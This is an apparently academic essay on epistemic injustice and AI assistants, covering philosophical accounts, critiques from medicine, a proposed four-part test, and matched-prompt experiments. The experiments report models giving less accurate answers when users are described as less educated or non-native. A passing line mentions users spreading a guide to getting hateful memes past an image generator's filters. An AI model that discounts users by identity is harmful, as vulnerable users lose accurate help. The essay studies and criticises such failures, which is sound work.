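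| Developers and deployers as the hearer | Depends on what the company knew or should have tested | Evidence that nobody could have foreseen the difference |
| Excess credibility | No wrong yet | Grace or a personnel officer trusting the reply over her own account |

As the last row shows, much can depend on what happens outside the conversation. If Grace finds the reply silly and looks up the procedure elsewhere, nobody has believed the machine over her. But if a personnel officer pastes her complaint into the same assistant and files the answer as an assessment, she is in something like Castleton's position.

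The accounts also lead to different conclusions if the assistant doubts every report of discrimination, including the white colleague's. On the dispositional account, the assistant shows no prejudice against Grace as an African worker, because it treats both speakers alike. Anderson and Miragoli could still find an injustice, because the people with the most discrimination to report lose the most, and the doubt may come from training text by people who have rarely experienced discrimination. Uniform doubt would also be easier for a company to notice, and so harder to excuse. If an experiment swapped the two speakers and found identical replies, it would therefore rule out an injustice on the dispositional account but not a structural one.

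## When the assistant lacks or overrides the speaker's concepts

Suppose the assistant fully believes Grace's account of the night shifts and drafts a complaint about "uneven scheduling". The draft uses only her facts but drops her word "discrimination", so the personnel officer who reads it will see a problem with the rota. The assistant never doubted what she said, so if the draft wrongs Grace, it does so through the concepts it uses, which makes this a question about hermeneutical injustice.

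Philosophers have described several ways software could cause this kind of wrong. Many of them were considering programs that score or sort people without conversing with them, so their arguments do not automatically apply to assistants.

### Four categories and their examples

Kay and colleagues divide the epistemic injustices of generative AI into four:

- Amplified testimonial injustice. A model picks up prejudiced accounts from its training text and repeats them to a huge audience. In January 2023 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ChatGPT to write up 100 false narratives, and it complied with 80. One of them called the grieving families of the Parkland school shooting "crisis actors".
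- Manipulative testimonial injustice. People deliberately use a model to discredit a group. Users of the forum 4chan passed around a guide to getting white supremacist memes past the filters of Microsoft's Bing Image Creator.
- Hermeneutical ignorance. A model misrepresents people's experience because it lacks the cultural knowledge to interpret it. The image generator Midjourney produced imaginary group selfies from the past in which Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors all had the same broad American grin.
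- Hermeneutical access injustice. What people can find out from a model depends on who they are. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 about an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants, it gave a lower average death toll in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language.

The two testimonial categories mostly concern what other people come to believe about a group, not how an assistant treats the user. The NewsGuard example also doesn't fit its category well. It looks more like manipulation because the testers deliberately asked for propaganda, and Kay and colleagues concede that the study simulated misinformation.

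The airstrike example is not obviously a case of hermeneutical injustice, because Turkish and Kurdish speakers both have the concept of a death toll. The problem is that they get different numbers when they ask. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, notes that philosophers also recognise distributive epistemic injustice, the unfair distribution of goods such as education and expertise. That seems a better name for this problem.

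Hermeneutical ignorance is therefore the category closest to Grace's draft. Kay and colleagues attribute it to models' lack of bodily experience and cultural history, and they contrast it with human ignorance, which dialogue and education can cure. That contrast is too sharp for an assistant, because a user can explain that her relatives never smile in portraits, and the explanation will affect the next reply. But she has to make the correction herself, and it normally lasts only for that conversation. All four examples come from 2023 systems, so they are better evidence that the categories make sense than of how assistants behave now.

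### Software that scores and sorts

Pozzi's second argument about opioid risk scores is that they involve "automated hermeneutical appropriation." To produce a score, a program must apply some definition of addiction risk, and no human oversees how that definition is set. Doctors act on the score, so the program's meaning of "addiction" replaces the one that doctor and patient might have worked out together. A patient who is then denied the drug cannot argue that the program's definition doesn't fit her, because neither she nor the doctor knows what it is.

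This argument is about classification. A user can ask an assistant what it means by addiction and dispute the answer, which nobody can do with a score. The argument would still apply if an assistant summarised patients' records for a doctor, because the patient would have no part in the exchange. Pozzi has also written directly about conversation, in work with De Proost on psychotherapy chatbots. In Mollema's summary, they worry that such a chatbot reflects the dominant worldviews in its training data, so people with unusual experiences have the added burden of not finding those experiences in its replies.

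*Contributory Injustice, Epistemic Calcification, and the Use of AI Systems in Healthcare* (Hardalupas, 2024) explains how a set of concepts can stay dominant after people have found better ones. Dotson had described how a body of knowledge can absorb new findings without being rebuilt, as a good scientific theory does. In epistemic calcification, the concepts have stopped adapting but remain dominant because an institution has built them into its forms, software and routines.

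Machine learning helps exclude speakers' concepts in stages. Developers choose the labels that a program will learn. Their dataset then determines what counts as evidence, so a program trained on photographs of skin conditions can't take account of how the skin feels. A hospital adopts the program, staff start to defer to it, and nobody replaces it. By then, a patient who understands her condition differently can't add that understanding to the system. Hardalupas classes this as contributory injustice.

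The main example is a program that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted medical costs as a proxy for need. Because providers spend less on Black patients, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting for this would raise Black patients' share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%, and that a new measure combining health with cost removed 84% of the bias. Hardalupas objects that even the improved program gives patients no chance to describe their needs in their own terms. This is true, but the size of the improvement suggests that most of the harm came from a bad proxy, which developers could replace without adopting anyone's concepts.

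A stronger example in the same paper comes from Os Keyes, who studied how researchers developing diagnostic tools for autism write about autistic people. The researchers portray them as socially abnormal and lacking in self-understanding, and a tool built on that research excludes autistic people's own accounts.

Hardalupas's cases all concern prognosis and diagnosis. An assistant is less rigid, because a user can tell it to drop the language of deficits. But one of the paper's criticisms applies directly to conversation. The bioethicist McDougall proposed medical systems that adapt to patients' values, so that someone who cares more about the quality of her life than its length would get a different ranking of cancer treatments. Hardalupas replies that this makes room for patients' preferences but not for their knowledge. An assistant can make the same mistake if it asks a user what matters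 to her and then explains her illness using only its own concepts.

Other people can help someone find the right concept. Milano and Prunkl (2025), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that profiling software hinders this by sorting people and showing each of them something different. People who suffer the same harm may therefore never discover that they share it. Because they cannot compare experiences, they find it harder to develop a concept for the harm or to adopt one that others have developed. Milano and Prunkl call this condition epistemic fragmentation. By contrast, members of the consciousness-raising group at Cornell that produced the phrase "sexual harassment" could compare their experiences in person.

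Milano and Prunkl write about profiling, but their argument applies to assistants more easily than Pozzi's or Hardalupas's, because conversations with assistants are usually private too. Forty care workers could each ask about their night shifts and get a sensible reply about their own rota without learning about the other thirty-nine. People do show replies to friends and post them online, so the workers would not be completely cut off. The danger is greatest when a user asks an assistant about a problem she would otherwise have taken to her colleagues.

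### One answer by default

In 2024 Nora Lindemann, who writes about chatbots as search engines, introduced the term "sealed knowledges". As Hartree Law explains it, some questions have several meaningful answers, but a chatbot gives one short, well-structured answer in a very plausible tone, with no hint that there are others. A page of search results at least shows that different people have written different things. In *Understanding the Relationality of LLMs in Online Search*, Bruns (2025) reports a later talk in which Lindemann distinguished knowledge, which is embodied and situated, from information, which is knowledge broken down so that people can pass it on. On that view, even an accurate answer may lose some of the knowledge it came from.

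Lindemann's argument is about conversation from the start. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, points out that current models can set several labelled interpretations side by side when someone asks for them. Razeghi worries that people take a single fluent reading as settled, so that a summary of a court case loses the dissenting opinion, or an account of a scripture loses a minority's interpretation. Mollema notes that a user has to know enough to suspect that another view exists before asking for it.

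Mollema extends the worry from single answers to whole cultures and calls the result generative hermeneutical erasure. It happens in five steps:

1. Training text comes mostly from English-language and Western sources.
2. A model trained on it explains things in Western concepts unless someone asks for others.
3. Nothing in the answers shows where the concepts come from, so they look universal. Mollema calls this a "view from nowhere".
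4. People who use assistants to learn and to look things up meet their own culture's concepts less often.
5. Those concepts gradually fall out of use, and with them a way of making sense of some experiences.

Some evidence supports the second step. Mohammad Atari and colleagues tested which words ChatGPT pairs in sets of three, such as bread, lettuce and oven. It strongly tended to pair words by category (bread with lettuce), as do people in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries. People elsewhere tend to pair them by function (bread with oven).

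Mollema's own example comes from the Akan people of Ghana. In Akan thought, *okra* gives life to the body, *sunsum* is the activating principle in a person, *mogya* (blood) stands for people's social nature, and *ntoro* is a spiritual inheritance from the father. In July 2025 Mollema asked ChatGPT four questions, including "What gives life to the body?" and "What drives a person?", and none of the answers used an Akan term.

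This was an informal test of one assistant, and nothing in the questions suggested an Akan reader. Mollema does not think that assistants should answer everyone in Akan terms, so it is hard to say what a fair answer would have been. The fourth and fifth steps are predictions. Confirming them would require evidence that people who rely heavily on assistants stop using concepts they once used. Another of Mollema's examples does not fit the five steps. The Chinese model DeepSeek declined to say who the artist Ai Weiwei is, but Ai is world-famous, so the most likely explanation is a deliberate restriction rather than a scarcity of training text about him.

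### Whether anything is missing

A simple objection to all of this is that hermeneutical injustice, as Fricker defined it, requires a gap in the shared stock of concepts, and there seems to be no gap if an assistant can explain a concept to anyone who asks. People can read about *okra* and *sunsum* on the internet, as Mollema acknowledges, so the words are very probably in the training text. The same is true of much of the vocabulary that marginalized groups have developed and written about.

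In *Trustworthy AI and Mechanical Expressivism*, Dogkas argues that a perspective can be present in the training data and still be lost during training. Dogkas and Miragoli both start from the fact that models learn statistical regularities, but Dogkas draws the stronger conclusion that models filter out rare perspectives as noise, and that training on human ratings then penalises the outliers that remain.

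This mistakes a default for a limit. A model predicts each word from its context, and a rare word becomes likely when the context calls for it. Suppose that one in 10,000 texts about what gives life to the body comes from an Akan setting, that 60% of those use the word *okra*, and that the others never do (leaving aside the vegetable). With no further clue, an ideal predictor gives the word a 0.006% chance of appearing. Now suppose the user's message contains *sunsum*, which occurs in half of the Akan texts and in one in a million of the others. The odds that the setting is Akan become

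$$\frac{1}{9{,}999} \times \frac{0.5}{0.000001} \approx 50$$

to one, or about 98%, and the chance of *okra* rises to about 59%. The figures are invented, and later training could push a real model away from this result. But they show that rarity mainly affects what a model does when the user has given it no cue.

Sometimes, though, the model does lack the concept, which may be too new. Hardalupas recounts how people whose COVID-19 symptoms persisted found that doctors could not help them, so they catalogued their experiences themselves and defined the condition now known as Long COVID. A model trained before they published would not have had the term, although the patients did. An assistant that searches the web can find a new term quickly, but only once someone has written about it there. Other concepts barely appear online. Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, notes that digitisation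 has favoured the collections of well-funded institutions in the Global North. In these cases the model lacks a concept that the community has, so the objection fails.

Ramsoomair also considers experiences that nobody has yet put into words, so collecting more text would not help. People discover these gaps through what Medina calls epistemic friction, the tension between someone's experience and the account everybody else gives. Ramsoomair argues that assistants' smooth prose removes the disagreements and misunderstandings in which this friction shows up. That is plausible, but the further claim that AI can use only what is explicit in its training data is too strong, because a model can combine ideas and propose a new term. It cannot establish alone that the term fits. People who have had the experience need to try the term out and compare their experiences, so Milano and Prunkl's worry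 about isolation applies here too.

Even a real gap is not always an injustice. As Clanchy (2023) explains in *Whose Hermeneutical Marginalization?*, Fricker holds that someone who cannot make herself understood suffers a hermeneutical injustice only if this results from the exclusion of a group she belongs to. So an assistant that misreads a sailing club's slang fails the club's members but does not wrong them in this sense. Clanchy thinks the condition cannot account for one of Fricker's central cases, from Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, in which a man struggles to convince others that a stalker is dangerous. The condition is still useful for thinking about assistants because it leads us to ask why the material is scarce. If Mollema is right, Akan concepts are scarce partly because colonial powers imposed their own languages and ways of thinking, whereas nothing similar explains the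 scarcity of the sailing club's slang.

### Having the concept and not using it

In many cases, then, the assistant has the community's concept but uses a different one. This is much closer to contributory injustice, in which a hearer keeps using prejudiced concepts although the speaker's community has made better ones available. Mollema's answer to the objection that a model can define the Akan words supports this comparison. He writes that this ability is beside the point because the model does not use the words by default, so his complaint is that it leaves available concepts unused. Yet his taxonomy places erasure under hermeneutical injustice and lists contributory injustice separately, because he allows each kind of injustice only one parent category.

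One condition for contributory injustice is that the better concept is available, and the assistant clearly meets it. A supervisor who has never heard of gaslighting can claim ignorance, but that excuse doesn't apply to a model that defines the word correctly on request.

It is less clear that the dominant concept is prejudiced. A biological answer to "What gives life to the body?" does not demean anybody. But "uneven scheduling" removes Grace's claim that someone has treated her unfairly, and people with her complaint have an interest in keeping that claim. So how often an assistant swaps an unusual term for a common one is a poor measure of injustice, because what the swap removes matters more.

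Choice is the hardest condition for an assistant to meet. In Hardalupas's account of Dotson's idea, hearers choose to ignore the alternatives, and Mollema speaks of willful rejection. An assistant that produces the likelier word has not rejected anything in that sense. Kay and colleagues look for the willfulness in the people who create and oversee the technology, who may leave a misunderstanding in place even after seeing evidence of it. On this view, a default that began as an accident of the training data can become a contributory injustice once the developer knows about it and keeps it.

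What the user has typed also matters. Imagine a Ghanaian student who has slept badly since a family quarrel. If she asks only why she can't sleep, an answer about stress ignores nothing she has said. If she writes that the quarrel has troubled her *sunsum*, and the reply talks about anxiety throughout, the assistant has dropped her concept. It could have used her word without taking a position on whether *sunsum* exists. If she objects and it happens again, the exchange looks very much like a refusal, whatever is happening inside the model. Mollema's questions to ChatGPT resemble the student's plain question about sleep, so they are weak evidence of contributory injustice. A better test would put the community's term in the prompt and see how the reply treats it.

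### Supplying a concept the user lacked

Changing a user's words can also help her a great deal. Someone who describes her manager's remarks at length and asks whether she is being oversensitive may never have heard the legal term "hostile work environment". An assistant can tell her the term and explain what the law requires. She lacks a word that other people already have, which must be far more common than having an experience nobody has named. Hardalupas quotes the writer Esmé Weijun Wang on the comfort of having a diagnosis: "I like to know that I'm not pioneering an inexplicable experience." But Hardalupas adds that trans people have often had to accept a medical account of themselves to get care, so a term that helps some people may constrain others.

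Despite their criticism, Kay and colleagues argue that assistants could supply concepts to users. An assistant could suggest other interpretations of an experience, find similar stories in history, or pass on the experiences of other users who have agreed to share them. This last idea would partly address Milano and Prunkl's worry, since the forty care workers could then hear about one another. Kay and colleagues also suggest that models may be less tied to our habitual interpretations because they are so unlike us, although training them towards a "neutral" voice, which in practice is the dominant group's, reduces this advantage. They present these ideas as possibilities and report no trials. They also say that such conversations cannot replace the gatherings in which marginalized groups build their own concepts.

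An assistant today could tell someone in Carmita Wood's position that the law calls what happened to her sexual harassment, and suggest how to put it on the benefits form. That might well have won Wood the benefits. But if Berenstain is right that Wood's real problem was people in power who would not listen, a new term would have helped only to the extent that it obliged them to listen. Replacing Wood's own words with the official phrase would also have removed her explanation of the professor's conduct, that he saw women as inferior.

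An assistant can therefore change a user's wording in exactly the same way whether it is supplying a concept or overriding one. The difference depends on whether the user recognises her experience in the new term, and whether she can keep her own term if she doesn't. Her recognition is good evidence but not proof that the term fits, especially when it comes from a fluent assistant that tends to take her side. A man whose assistant calls his wife's forgetfulness "gaslighting" may feel that the word explains his whole marriage even if it doesn't.

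## When a discount is unjust and what would prove it

People misremember dates, misread labels and sometimes lie, so an assistant is often right not to fully believe what a user writes. Several critics accept that epistemic injustice exists and is wrong, but think writers allege it too readily, without working out how much belief the speaker deserved or why the hearer gave less. Hummel, a philosopher who writes about AI in medicine, makes this criticism most fully in *Privilege Under Review* (2026). Most of the dispute has been about doctors and patients, but much of it applies to assistants too.

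### How much belief a report warrants

Delia, a hospital cleaner, tells an assistant that the pharmacy has given her tablets of the wrong strength. She has already mentioned that they look different from the last box and make her dizzy. Suppose those facts alone make a pharmacy error 30% likely. Say that 80% of people in her position would make her statement after a real error, and 20% would make it when there was no error. Its strength as evidence, or likelihood ratio, is then 4, and multiplying the starting odds by that gives

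$$\frac{0.30}{0.70} \times 4 \approx 1.71, \quad \text{which is a probability of} \quad \frac{1.71}{2.71} \approx 0.63$$

Now suppose the assistant takes Delia's non-standard spelling as a sign that she can't read a label, and treats the ratio as 1.5. The odds come to only 0.64, a probability of 0.39. Her credibility deficit is the difference, 0.24. (The figures are invented.)

But 0.39 could also be the right answer. Perhaps the label is in a language Delia reads badly, and people who read it badly report a wrong strength 60% of the time when there is an error and 40% of the time when there isn't. Her statement then does have a ratio of 1.5, and the assistant's discount is warranted. Generalisations can justify such a discount. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* points out that doctors need reliable generalisations to make diagnoses.

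The same figure can also arise when the assistant trusts Delia fully. If an error was 14% likely to begin with, a report with a ratio of 4 raises the probability to 39%. An observer who knows only that the assistant is 39% confident can't tell whether it has wronged her.

The reply may not reveal even that much, because an assistant can underrate a speaker and still give her a good answer. At either 39% or 63% confidence, a sensible adviser would tell Delia to ring the pharmacy before taking another tablet, since the call takes little effort and a wrong dose could do real harm.

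Suppose Delia reads poorly because her town had bad schools. Coady's *Two Concepts of Epistemic Injustice* (2010) separates the unfair distribution of goods such as education from unfair deficits in credibility. It finds a tension between them, because the more an unjust society has kept a group ignorant, the weaker the group's complaint about not being believed. Coady writes (quoted in Hummel) that if the group's members are wrong about the question at hand, "it is surely just as well if they are not given much credibility".

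Coady prefers to solve this by sorting the claims, because people can be unjustly ignorant about some things and unjustly disbelieved about others. Delia may be unreliable about what the label says but still be the best available authority on when the dizziness started. This approach suits assistants because one message often contains both kinds of claim. An assistant can ask for a photo of the label while accepting what she says about the dizziness.

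Byskov (2020), in *What Makes Epistemic Injustice an "Injustice"?*, holds that people suffer this injustice only if they have relevant knowledge, and that a stake in the decision is not enough. Passengers care about the safety of their plane, but nobody wrongs them by not asking how to fly it. It is hard to decide what knowledge is relevant, however. A passenger who cannot fly may still be the only person who has seen smoke coming from the wing, and a pilot who assumes that passengers know nothing useful would not hear about it. Byskov's condition also conflicts with Miragoli's view that the botany student's committee would have wronged her even if the sweetgrass pickers had been mistaken. The condition works better for cases where someone is wrongly disbelieved than for cases where someone is wrongly prevented from finding something out.

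Even an accurate discount can result from injustice. *Self-fulfilling testimonial injustice* describes credibility deficits that help create the conditions that make them accurate. For example, pharmacists who assume that Delia won't understand a label may stop explaining labels to her, which makes her later reports less reliable. Lackey (2018), in *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods*, argues more generally that a hearer can match belief to the evidence, as Fricker asks, and still commit a testimonial injustice. Doubting Delia's reading of the label may be correct and still be part of an injustice to her. But an assistant that ignored the evidence about the label could leave her taking the wrong dose, so the remedy has to be something other than believing her.

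### Showing that prejudice was the cause

Hummel thinks epistemic injustice probably does happen in medicine, because doctors are no more immune to bias than anyone else, but he objects to presuming it in particular cases. If testimonial injustice is a credibility deficit caused by prejudice, whoever alleges it has to find out what the hearer relied on and show that it was prejudice. A tendency to discount what certain people say is not enough, because it may have another cause or may follow the evidence. Hummel thinks anyone who uses Anderson's structural account or Dotson's work on exclusion must likewise show that the features the theory describes are present.

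Hummel's main example of another cause is automation bias, the tendency of people who use decision-support software to trust it too much. Researchers have documented this in clinicians much better than prejudice against patients' testimony. A doctor who overrides a patient because of what the software shows may do so with every patient. Hummel accepts that this is bad, but it involves no judgment about a social group. Pozzi has replied to commentators that her medical cases involve more than automation bias.

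Assistants can also discount people for reasons unrelated to who they are. An assistant might give short answers to short messages, whoever sends them. If people who find writing hard send shorter messages, they will get worse answers on average. On Hummel's reasoning this is not prejudice, and a company could fix it by changing how the assistant handles length. Anderson could still call it unjust if bad schooling explains why those users write less.

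Two groups of clinicians and ethicists have made similar criticisms of the research on healthcare. Kious, Lewis and Kim (2023), in *Epistemic injustice and the psychiatrist*, accept that race and gender biases exist throughout medicine and that doctors should correct them. But they deny that psychiatrists often wrong patients because of the patients' diagnoses. They argue that a psychiatric diagnosis, unlike race or gender, often bears on how reliable someone is. They also object that critics generalise from a few cases without showing that the cases are typical. In one case, a woman feared that her partner would leave her, and clinicians treated the fear as a delusion, although it was justified. Kious and colleagues suspect that the clinicians made an understandable mistake, since she did have psychosis.

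They add that psychiatrists decide what to believe over time. If a patient says that he is Elon Musk's adult son, the staff will doubt him at first, but they will also interview him again, ring his relatives and look up his records. By the end they will probably know. This argument defends a hospital well but is weaker for an assistant, which often answers within seconds and may never learn what happened next. An assistant that starts out doubting a claim can correct itself only if it asks a question or looks something up, or if the user comes back.

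Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, looked for empirical studies of how common epistemic injustice is in medicine and found none. They list nine central claims of the field, including that the injustice is common and that clinicians see patients as emotionally compromised. Later papers often support such claims by citing earlier papers that had acknowledged having no empirical evidence for them.

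Nielsen and colleagues also find no agreed criterion for telling when the injustice has occurred. Some published cases rest only on an observer's account, and others only on the patient's. In their main example, the philosopher Havi Carel watched a hospital doctor stitch a woman's wounds after childbirth. The woman cried out that it really hurt and asked about anaesthetic, and he answered that there was no need because he was nearly finished. Carel and her co-author Ian James Kidd thought he had either failed to register the woman's pain or not considered it worth a response. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that he may have had one stitch left, while an injection would have meant at least two more pinpricks. In that case, he would have believed her but explained himself badly. The published case includes neither his reasons nor her view of what happened.

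### What should count as evidence

Aftab (2023), in *Epistemic justice is an essential component of good psychiatric care*, replies to Kious and colleagues' fear that psychiatrists will feel obliged to believe whatever patients tell them. He argues that justice requires only that "beliefs should be attributed the credence that is merited", and that it is unjust to depart from one's usual standards when the speaker belongs to a marginalised group. His example is a psychiatric patient whose serious physical complaint a hospital attributes to anxiety. A slogan such as "believe patients" would work the way the philosopher Amia Srinivasan says "believe women" does, by countering an existing tendency to disbelieve without replacing the standard of evidence.

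Kious and colleagues say that such failures already violate ordinary standards of good care, so the concept of epistemic injustice adds little. In a later essay, *What does epistemic justice add to good clinical practice?*, Aftab answers that there is no authoritative manual of good practice, only overlapping codes, local habits and what trainees pick up. The concept can therefore help people decide what good practice should be. This applies even more to AI assistants, because developers are still writing the standards for them.

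The main reply to Nielsen and colleagues comes from a research project on epistemic injustice in healthcare that includes Carel. In *A reply to "Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare"*, Byrne, Carel and colleagues (2026) agree that the field has few systematic studies and needs more, but object to making large quantitative studies a precondition. They also point out that a doctor can have a sensible, conscious reason for ignoring a remark and still be unconsciously prejudiced. The doctor with the needle might have believed, without noticing it, that women exaggerate pain after childbirth, or the standard procedure might have that assumption built into it. This is a fair point, but it shows only that prejudice might have been at work in that room.

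Byrne and colleagues have better evidence in research on stigma, which shows that many clinicians hold prejudices about people with certain illnesses. In one questionnaire, health professionals say whether they would attribute a patient's chest pain to mental illness if the patient had one. Agreement is a warning sign, but it does not show what a clinician does with a real patient. Byrne and colleagues also mention a large Norwegian survey in which patients who report more epistemic injustice are also lonelier and more depressed. The survey cannot settle whether clinicians were prejudiced either, because it records how patients feel they were treated, which loneliness or depression could affect.

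A doctor told Carel and Kidd that patients say many irrelevant things, such as that their elbow hurts when they eat lettuce, and Nielsen and colleagues agree that doctors can safely ignore such remarks. Byrne and colleagues reply that leafy vegetables contain a lot of nickel and that some people have a nickel allergy that causes joint pain. The allergy disproportionately affects women, and Byrne and colleagues argue that sexism is one reason doctors still know too little about many such conditions. This reverses Coady's tension, because an unjust society has left the doctor, rather than the patient, ignorant. Most people whose elbows hurt after eating lettuce probably don't have the allergy, but the remark deserves a follow-up question.

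Philosophers also disagree about whether asking for proof is fair. In *Recognizing epistemic injustice in healthcare*, Færge, Muldtofte and colleagues (2026) warn that it may repeat an old pattern in which suffering becomes "real" only once someone has quantified it. Hummel largely agrees, and accepts that insisting on a narrow kind of evidence can itself be an epistemic injustice. Fibromyalgia patients, for example, have symptoms that standard tests do not pick up, so a rule that only test results count would exclude them from the start. But he thinks nobody can do without evidence, and that the solution is to use a wider range of it.

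Floris (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice and Medical Data*, suggests using existing records. Women wait longer for diagnosis across many conditions. Delay alone does not prove injustice, because some conditions, such as endometriosis, vary between patients and are hard to see on a scan. Floris argues that the case for injustice is stronger when different sources of evidence support the same conclusion across many conditions. The most useful sources are experiments in which clinicians read identical clinical information about a patient described as either a man or a woman. If they manage the two differently, the recorded symptoms cannot explain the difference.

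How much evidence someone needs depends on the claim. A patient who says that one doctor dismissed her needs evidence about that appointment, while someone who says that such dismissals are widespread in medicine needs to count them. Both kinds of evidence are easier to get for assistants than for doctors. In an afternoon, a researcher can give an assistant nearly the same case a thousand times with a different age, accent or diagnosis, but no one can send the woman from the hospital back to the same doctor that way. Critics can therefore reasonably expect better evidence about assistants than the field has produced about hospitals.

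### The opioid score and other values

Hummel does accept one charge of epistemic injustice, against NarxCare, the American prescription-monitoring system behind Pozzi's argument about opioid scores. He cites commentators who found that the system inflated scores for marginalised patients and that there was too little evidence to support its wide use. In 2021 Gerald Cochran and colleagues compared one of its measures with a standard screening test for substance misuse. Patients whom the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor general health and severe pain. Clinicians in practice have to use such systems. Hummel concludes that the system is given more weight than patients and doctors who have relevant knowledge, even though it is less reliable, and that this is epistemic injustice.

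Some of the disagreement between the score and the screening test may not be error, because the score was for overdose and the test was for misuse. The screening test is a questionnaire, so the evidence against the score came largely from asking patients about themselves.

Hummel's verdict on NarxCare does not meet his own requirement about causes, because he doesn't show that prejudice led anyone to rely on the score. He does show that the score is inaccurate and that its errors fall on people already badly off. NarxCare therefore fits Anderson's structural account much better than Fricker's. If it counts as an injustice, as it seems it should, an unwarranted discount that falls mainly on disadvantaged people can be enough to make an injustice.

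Even an accurate risk score would leave open what the goal should be. Hummel separates deciding what the problem is from solving it. If a monitoring system lowers the number of prescriptions, staff may start to treat fewer prescriptions as the goal. A patient may know little about her statistical risk of addiction and still have good reason to say that this is the wrong goal for people in constant pain. On the narrower question of risk, Hummel argues that a sufficiently accurate score could rightly outweigh both the patient's word and the doctor's. Refusing to use it would then give them more authority than they had earned.

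Hummel also argues that other values can outweigh epistemic justice. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio treat epistemic justice as a condition for meaningful human control of medical AI, which requires that a system respond to human reasons and that people be answerable for what it does. Hummel replies that human reasons often conflict. Medical ethics already weighs respect for a patient's choices against preventing harm, and either can take priority. A doctor may give a proven treatment against a patient's will in one case and accept a competent refusal of chemotherapy in another. Hummel sees no reason why epistemic justice should always take priority.

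That is true in principle, but removing a prejudiced discount makes the hearer more accurate, so justice and good care usually require the same thing. They conflict when the hearer can't tell reliable speakers from unreliable ones. Suppose an assistant refuses to give lethal-dose figures to anyone who says she is a nurse, because some people who say so are planning to harm themselves. It treats honest nurses as possible liars to protect others. The developer may be justified, but should still look for a way to let nurses prove who they are.

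### Which speakers the theory covers

Fricker does not give a complete list of the social types that identity prejudice can target. Nielsen and colleagues read her as concerned with marginalised groups such as women, Black people, the working class, and sexual and religious minorities. They doubt that patients belong among these groups, because illness can weaken a person's ability to give an accurate account and being a woman cannot. Byrne and colleagues accept that illness can have this effect, but reply that the limits are often narrow or temporary and that hearers treat them as general. Someone under sedation may be confused about what day it is but right that her leg hurts. A diagnosis is therefore a reason to examine particular claims, but not to distrust everything the person says.

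Religion is therefore within the theory's scope, at least for minorities. Kious and colleagues discuss a published case of a former nun who burned incense to ward off demons. A hospital admitted her against her will for psychosis, and later decided that she had been acting on her religious beliefs. They regard the admission as simply bad practice, since a skilled clinician can tell unusual religion from illness. But the case is useful for assistants because it shows that a hearer can believe a speaker without sharing her religion, as the staff could have accepted her reason for lighting the incense without believing in demons.

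Prejudice against political views is harder to classify. A known dissident in a one-party state clearly faces systematic prejudice, as Tom Robinson did. A supporter of a large party in a democracy usually doesn't, because people in one office may distrust her while people in the next share her views. Prejudice against her could still produce an incidental testimonial injustice, like the one Fricker's journal referees commit.

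A viewpoint also differs from race or sex because it consists partly of claims about the world, some of them false. A user who opposes vaccination might write that vaccines cause autism and that her son had a seizure a few hours after an injection. The assistant has strong evidence against the first statement and should reject it. The second is an eyewitness report, and her opinions are at most weak evidence about whether the seizure happened. If the assistant doubts the seizure because of the kind of person who says such things, her viewpoint is lowering her credibility as accent did in Fricker's account. The same test applies to users of any politics. An assistant may disagree with a user's views, but it should have to justify giving her less credibility on matters that those views do not bear on.

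### A four-part test

These arguments suggest four conditions for reading studies of assistants. A study that meets all of them has strong evidence of a testimonial injustice.

| Condition | What would support it | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Less uptake | The reply is less accurate or complete than another speaker gets for the same message, or ignores part of what she reported | The speaker's feeling that the reply was cold |
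| Caused by identity or its markers | The gap appears when only the speaker's stated identity or manner of speaking changes | A gap between groups who asked different questions |
| Below what was warranted | Evidence that the trait does not make the speaker less reliable on this question, or that her statement was true and well supported | A gap between speakers, if the trait could bear on reliability |
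| Harmful | Someone loses information, money, treatment or standing, or stops asking | A change of wording that leaves the user with equally good help |

The first condition refers to uptake because a hearer can fail a speaker without disbelieving her. *Inaudible and invisible*, a paper on pain, reports an argument that some clinicians don't ask the follow-up questions that would bring out a fuller account. An assistant does much the same when it accepts Delia's statement and then gives her a paragraph on storing tablets safely.

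The third condition is the hardest to establish for reports about a user's own life, because a researcher needs to know how much belief the report deserved. It is much easier to establish when the user asks for a fact. The time limit for an employment claim is the same however the user spells, so nothing about her reliability could justify a less accurate answer. An assistant may reasonably explain the limit in simpler words, as long as it gives the correct one.

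Requiring harm makes the test stricter than Fricker's theory, in which disbelieving someone out of prejudice already wrongs them as a knower. The stricter standard is useful for a study of software because small differences in wording are easy to find and many of them do the user no harm.

An assistant can fail to meet these conditions and still be unjust, for example by doubting all reports of discrimination equally. The philosopher Luzzi describes another case the test would miss, in which two prejudices cancel out and the speaker gets exactly the credibility she deserves. Suppose an assistant trusts anyone who claims to be a nurse too much and anyone who writes non-standard English too little. A nurse who writes non-standard English might then get the right answer by luck. A study that compared her only with someone who writes standard English and states no occupation would find no difference.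 To find both prejudices, the researchers would have to vary her stated job and her English separately.

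## Experiments that change who the speaker is said to be

A matched-prompt experiment keeps the question or the facts fixed and changes only what the model is told about the speaker. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, ran one on three models from 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3 8B. They put a short first-person biography before each of 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. The biographies differed in the user's education, English proficiency and country of origin. For comparison, the models also answered every question without a biography.

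One part of the experiment used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording, so that little except education differed within a pair. The models gave these percentages of correct answers:

| Biography | Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | Llama 3 8B, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 78.2 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 94.1 | 76.5 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
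| Iranian, more educated | 94.8 | 77.4 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 74.1 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
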